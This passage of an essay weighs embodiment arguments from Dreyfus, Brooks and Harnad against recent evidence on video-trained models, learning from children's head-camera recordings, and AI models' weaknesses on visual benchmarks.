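The amount of video is no longer the obstacle. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's colleagues at Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video, over 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake. According to the summary in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, training on less than 62 hours of robot video then enabled it to make robot arms pick up and place objects in two unfamiliar laboratories. This is a good result for so little robot data, but far from what a four-year-old can do. LeCun blames the method. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he recalls being surprised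 at how well prediction worked for text after he had spent at least ten years trying it on video. A program can give a probability to every possible next word, but not to every possible next video frame. He proposes predicting an abstract description of the scene instead, so his argument, though it resembles one about hardware, is ultimately about algorithms.

*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on what children see and hear, using 2,441 hours of video from cameras worn by 48 children. That is about seven months of one child's waking time. The models learned to match words to pictures from which words and sights occurred together. Given the name of a common object and four photographs, the best model chose correctly 81.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. But that model's image-processing component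 had already learned from 1.7 billion internet images. When this component learned only from the children's video, the models scored far lower.

Most of the speech was little help because only about 10% of the utterances referred to something visible. Training on those alone raised the best score to 88.8%. A program that learned only from the transcripts matched adults' judgments of which nouns are related better than the best model with vision did, with a correlation of 0.45 against 0.31. So training on a child's experience did not make these models learn like a child. However, the models could not choose where to look or pick anything up, and a supporter of Brooks could blame the result on that.

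Children need much less language than models do. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts a child's total at about 100 million words by age 13. A model with 160 million parameters needed about 230 billion words to reach 74% on a grammar test where guessing scores about 50%. Children's experience of sights, sounds and actions may explain the difference, but so might a better learning method or what evolution has built into the brain.

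### Where the best models still fail

In an April 2026 lecture, LeCun called AI systems "completely helpless" in the physical world (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). That was an exaggeration, since Physical Intelligence's robots had already washed a greasy frying pan. But models are markedly weak at vision.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included a picture. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. People, tested on a larger set of candidate questions, did best on vision and worst on mathematics and rule-following, where the models did best.

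The researchers also varied how much the models reasoned before answering, which amounts to a slow-run test. The strict score below is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on each of four attempts.

| Gemini 4 Carbon | Little reasoning | Much reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and rule-following | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

Using more compute at run time to let a model think for longer does little for vision. If the model has misread the picture, it mostly keeps reasoning from the same mistake.

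This does not mean that the models need bodies. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about as well on vision (90.2%) as on reasoning and language (88.9%). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 73.9% on vision. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that earlier models had failed, so their test is not a fair sample of what people ask. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 other visual questions that people find easy.

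*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports the result most favourable to Brooks, who wrote in 1990 that seeing is active and depends on the task. Its tasks include scanning a whole picture for scattered details and tracing a path step by step. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people averaged 96.1%. However, looking again at part of a picture requires only a program that can select and enlarge it. Newer models have also appeared since the test came out in July.

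### What is left of the claim

The evidence counts most heavily against Dreyfus and Brooks's claim that intelligence cannot develop without a body. The narrower claim that acting is necessary for learning physical skills survives, and has some support from animal research. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs, in which one walked around and pulled the other in a small carriage, so that both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that had walked put out their paws normally when approaching a surface. A similar experiment with robots would train one network on a robot's own movements and an identical network on recordings of them. If the second network never caught up, however many recordings it was trained on, that would be good evidence that recordings alone are not enough to learn physical skills.

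The argument about data is only partly right. Text conveys some things poorly, such as how movements feel, and pictures help with some visual knowledge. But a camera can supply pictures without a body, and a million hours of video were not enough with current methods.

Harnad's version of the claim was never stated precisely enough to be proved wrong. The roboticist Luc Steels wrote in a 2008 title that the symbol grounding problem "has been solved", but *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) called the problem ill-posed, and *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) found that none of the many proposed solutions seemed to explain how symbols can be about anything. These writers disagreed about what a solution would have to do, so no robot could have resolved the dispute. It is also unclear what equipment would satisfy the claim, since a camera sends its program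 numbers, just as a keyboard does, and *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* notes that concepts can also be grounded in the situation and the environment. Anyone who thinks a language model's correct answers are no evidence of meaning can say the same about a robot that hands over the right cup.
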